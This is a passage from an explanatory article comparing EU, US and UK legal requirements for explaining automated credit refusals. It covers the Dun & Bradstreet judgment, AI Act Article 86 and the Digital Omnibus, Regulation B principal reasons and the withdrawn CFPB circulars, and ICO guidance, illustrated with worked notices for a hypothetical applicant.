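In that case, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered an explanation of the assessment from Dun & Bradstreet, which argued that its method was a trade secret. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK only that it gave certain data about her equal weight, and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which didn't fit the refusal.

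A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive much more information, including the mathematical formula, the value the company gave CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought CK should receive a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's explanation.

The Court of Justice took a middle course:

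- The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form.
- She must be able to understand which of her data it used.
- The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.
- A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.
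- The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

The Court based these requirements on the purpose of the right. People can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest an automated decision, but they can't do this effectively unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

A trade secret doesn't automatically override the right either. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

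### How the four formats fare under the judgment

In its remark about describing every step, the Court objected to explanations that are too long or too hard to understand. That doesn't seem to rule out Ana's decision path, whose three tests fit into two sentences, but it could rule out a path with 40 tests. Even for Ana, the two-feature sufficient reason would be the safer choice.

Feature importance seems less likely to meet the legal requirement. "Equal weighting" is a crude importance explanation, and an Austrian court had already found that it didn't allow CK to understand her score. Ana would learn much the same from her Shapley values, that her debt ratio and income counted equally against her, but she would struggle to contest the decision without the thresholds.

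The Court came closest to endorsing counterfactuals, though it left the final judgement to the Vienna court. A single counterfactual may still not be enough. "With an income of 50,000, we would have approved you" doesn't tell Ana that the bank also used her payment record and debt ratio. The Court also referred to the extent to which a variation in the data would have led to a different result, which seems to fit a range better than a single target.

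A similar past case would probably not meet the legal requirement on its own because it doesn't describe any procedure. It could also reveal another customer's finances. The scores on the expert's list raised the same problem, and the Court again left it to an authority or court to weigh the two people's rights.

The words "actually applied" matter for any explanation that comes from something other than the model. A surrogate tree's path or a language model's account of its own decision may describe a procedure that the bank didn't apply.

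A notice that meets the Court's conditions could be short:

> Our software decided your application automatically, using your payment record, debt ratio and income. It refuses applicants whose debt ratio is above 40% and whose income is below 50,000. Yours were 45% and 42,000. Your one missed payment did not affect the result, although two would have led to a refusal. We would have approved you if your yearly debt repayments had been 16,800 or less instead of 18,900, or if you had earned at least 47,250 with the same repayments. You can contest the decision, ask a member of staff to review it and tell us your view.

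This combines a sufficient reason with two counterfactuals. It also gives Ana the recorded figures, so she can check them against her payslips.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right is less certain to apply if a loan officer uses the tree's output but makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. That ruling probably wouldn't cover a tree whose output the officer often rejects.

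Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include evaluating people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). Affected people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*).

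None of the four formats describes the system's role in the decision. A decision path shows how the tree reached its recommendation, but not whether the loan officer considered anything else. The bank would have to add something like "our software recommended refusal, and a loan officer checked your documents and agreed".

On paper, Article 86 already applies, though it is harder to say whether Ana can use it yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, which Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also gives. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed some of the rules for high-risk systems. Its official text on EUR-Lex moves Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list that includes credit assessment. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus does not amend it or give it a new date.

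Article 86 probably gives Ana nothing yet, for two reasons. First, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. Second, if a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed rules start, the Omnibus applies the Act to the company operating it only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onward. Read literally, this exempts the bank's current tree until December 2027, and afterwards too if the bank does not change the design. It is unclear whether retraining the tree with a different income threshold would be a significant change.

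The operative text of the Omnibus refers to the whole regulation and to all operators, which makes it difficult to argue that the grace period doesn't cover the duty to answer a customer's question. The argument would be that the grace period was meant to spare manufacturers from redesigning and recertifying products, and that answering a question requires neither. The Omnibus's introduction offers some support for this, since it explains the grace period mainly in terms of products and certification.

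In November 2024, a Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 86 entitles a consumer to know how a telecoms company automatically calculated his bills (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making*, 2025). Before the Omnibus became law, Smith argued in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) that neither this case nor a second one could succeed under Article 86 yet.

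Even when Article 86 takes full effect, it may add little for borrowers, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, reproduced by Lawplayer, requires member states to give consumers a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing. This right also covers partly automated assessments, so it can apply to the loan officer's decision. Member states must apply their national versions of the directive from 20 November 2026. Article 86 is likely to matter more in areas such as hiring, where no comparable rule exists.

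It is also less clear how Article 86 will be enforced than many other duties in the Act. The amended text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* leaves it off the list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Member states must still set penalties for any breach of the Act, and Ana could complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems.

### Principal reasons in the United States

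The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refusal notice must either give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score.

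Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed limit on the number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

For Ana, two phrases from the regulation's sample form would probably be enough:

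> Income insufficient for amount of credit requested. Excessive obligations in relation to income.

The notice doesn't have to include the thresholds, Ana's recorded figures or any change that would have led to approval. It is close to a feature-importance explanation without the numbers. The same notice would probably fail the European test, because Ana couldn't work out from it how the tree reached its decision.

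A letter saying only that an income of 50,000 would have been enough might help Ana more, but it leaves out her debt ratio, which was a principal reason for the refusal. A letter that only described a similar past case wouldn't give a specific reason. A decision path contains the right reasons but also includes her payment record, which the bank shouldn't list because it didn't contribute to the refusal.

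For models that add up points, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the chosen average. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

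Suppose the bank replaced its tree with the loan formula that gives Ana a total of −1.3 and approves anyone above zero. With invented averages for the other applicants, the calculation looks like this:

| | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's points | +4.2 | −4.5 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Average just above the passing mark | +4.6 | −3.6 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Average for all applicants | +6.0 | −3.8 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
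| Ana's shortfall, first method | 0.4 | **0.9** | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Ana's shortfall, second method | **1.8** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The first method ranks her debt ratio first, and the second ranks her income first. A lender that gave only one reason could therefore choose the reason by choosing the method. The second method gives the same sizes as Shapley values measured against the average applicant, because this formula is just a weighted sum of features.

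A lender with a neural network can follow a similar procedure:

1. Calculate an importance score for each feature, using a chosen group of applicants as the baseline.
2. Discard the features that pushed the decision towards approval.
3. Rank the rest and keep the largest, usually no more than four.
4. Translate each one into a phrase the applicant will understand.

With the original tree, this works well for both applicants. Ana's payment record has a positive score, so step 2 removes it and leaves the two correct reasons. Omar's notice would list all three of his problems, though he wouldn't learn from it that he has to fix two of them.

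Fernández-Loría and colleagues showed that a feature can matter most to the score without affecting the decision. Step 3 would put such a feature at the top of the notice. The lender should therefore also calculate importance for the decision, and test whether changing the listed features would reverse the refusal.

### The withdrawn American guidance on complex models

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, took the position that a lender using complex algorithms must give specific and accurate reasons even if its model is too opaque for it to identify them easily. The bureau also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check how accurate those explanations are.

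Under a second circular, issued in 2023, a lender couldn't tick the nearest box on the sample form if none of the listed reasons accurately described why it had refused someone. This matters most for models with unusual inputs. If a lender refused Ana because of where she shops, "income insufficient" would be false, even if it was the closest phrase on the form.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the bureau withdrew together. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) describes the move as a return to formal rulemaking and a shift away from guidance that companies may have treated as binding.

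The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B. Lenders still have to give specific principal reasons, and neither text has an exception for complex models. But lenders no longer have the bureau's statement of how the duty applies to such models, so a lender could now argue more easily that an approximate explanation is good enough. It would still have to reconcile that argument with the requirement to give the reasons for its actual decision.

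### British guidance on explaining AI decisions

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts can take the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

The most detailed British advice is *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), by the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre. It distinguishes six kinds of explanation:

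- **Rationale:** the reasons for the decision, in plain language.
- **Responsibility:** who developed and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- **Data:** what data the organization used, and how.
- **Fairness:** what it did to avoid biased decisions, and whether it treated this person equitably.
- **Safety and performance:** what it did to make the system accurate, reliable and secure.
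- **Impact:** how it considered the system's effects on individuals and society.

All four formats mainly provide a rationale. The guidance covers importance scores, anchors, surrogates and counterfactuals as tools for explaining models that people can't read directly, and advises organizations to consider the risks before choosing such a model. Under the guidance, a notice doesn't have to give all six explanations equal space, and the organization should choose which ones to put first based on the setting, the people affected and what is at stake.

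The guidance is advisory, and it predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act relaxed British restrictions on fully automated decisions but kept the strictest limits for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, an organization must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The regulator marked the 2020 guidance as under review when the Act became law in June 2025.

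A British bank could start with the European notice, which already covers the rationale, the data and Ana's right to a review. To follow the 2020 guidance, it would add a named contact and a short account of how often the tree is wrong and how the bank checks it for unfair treatment.
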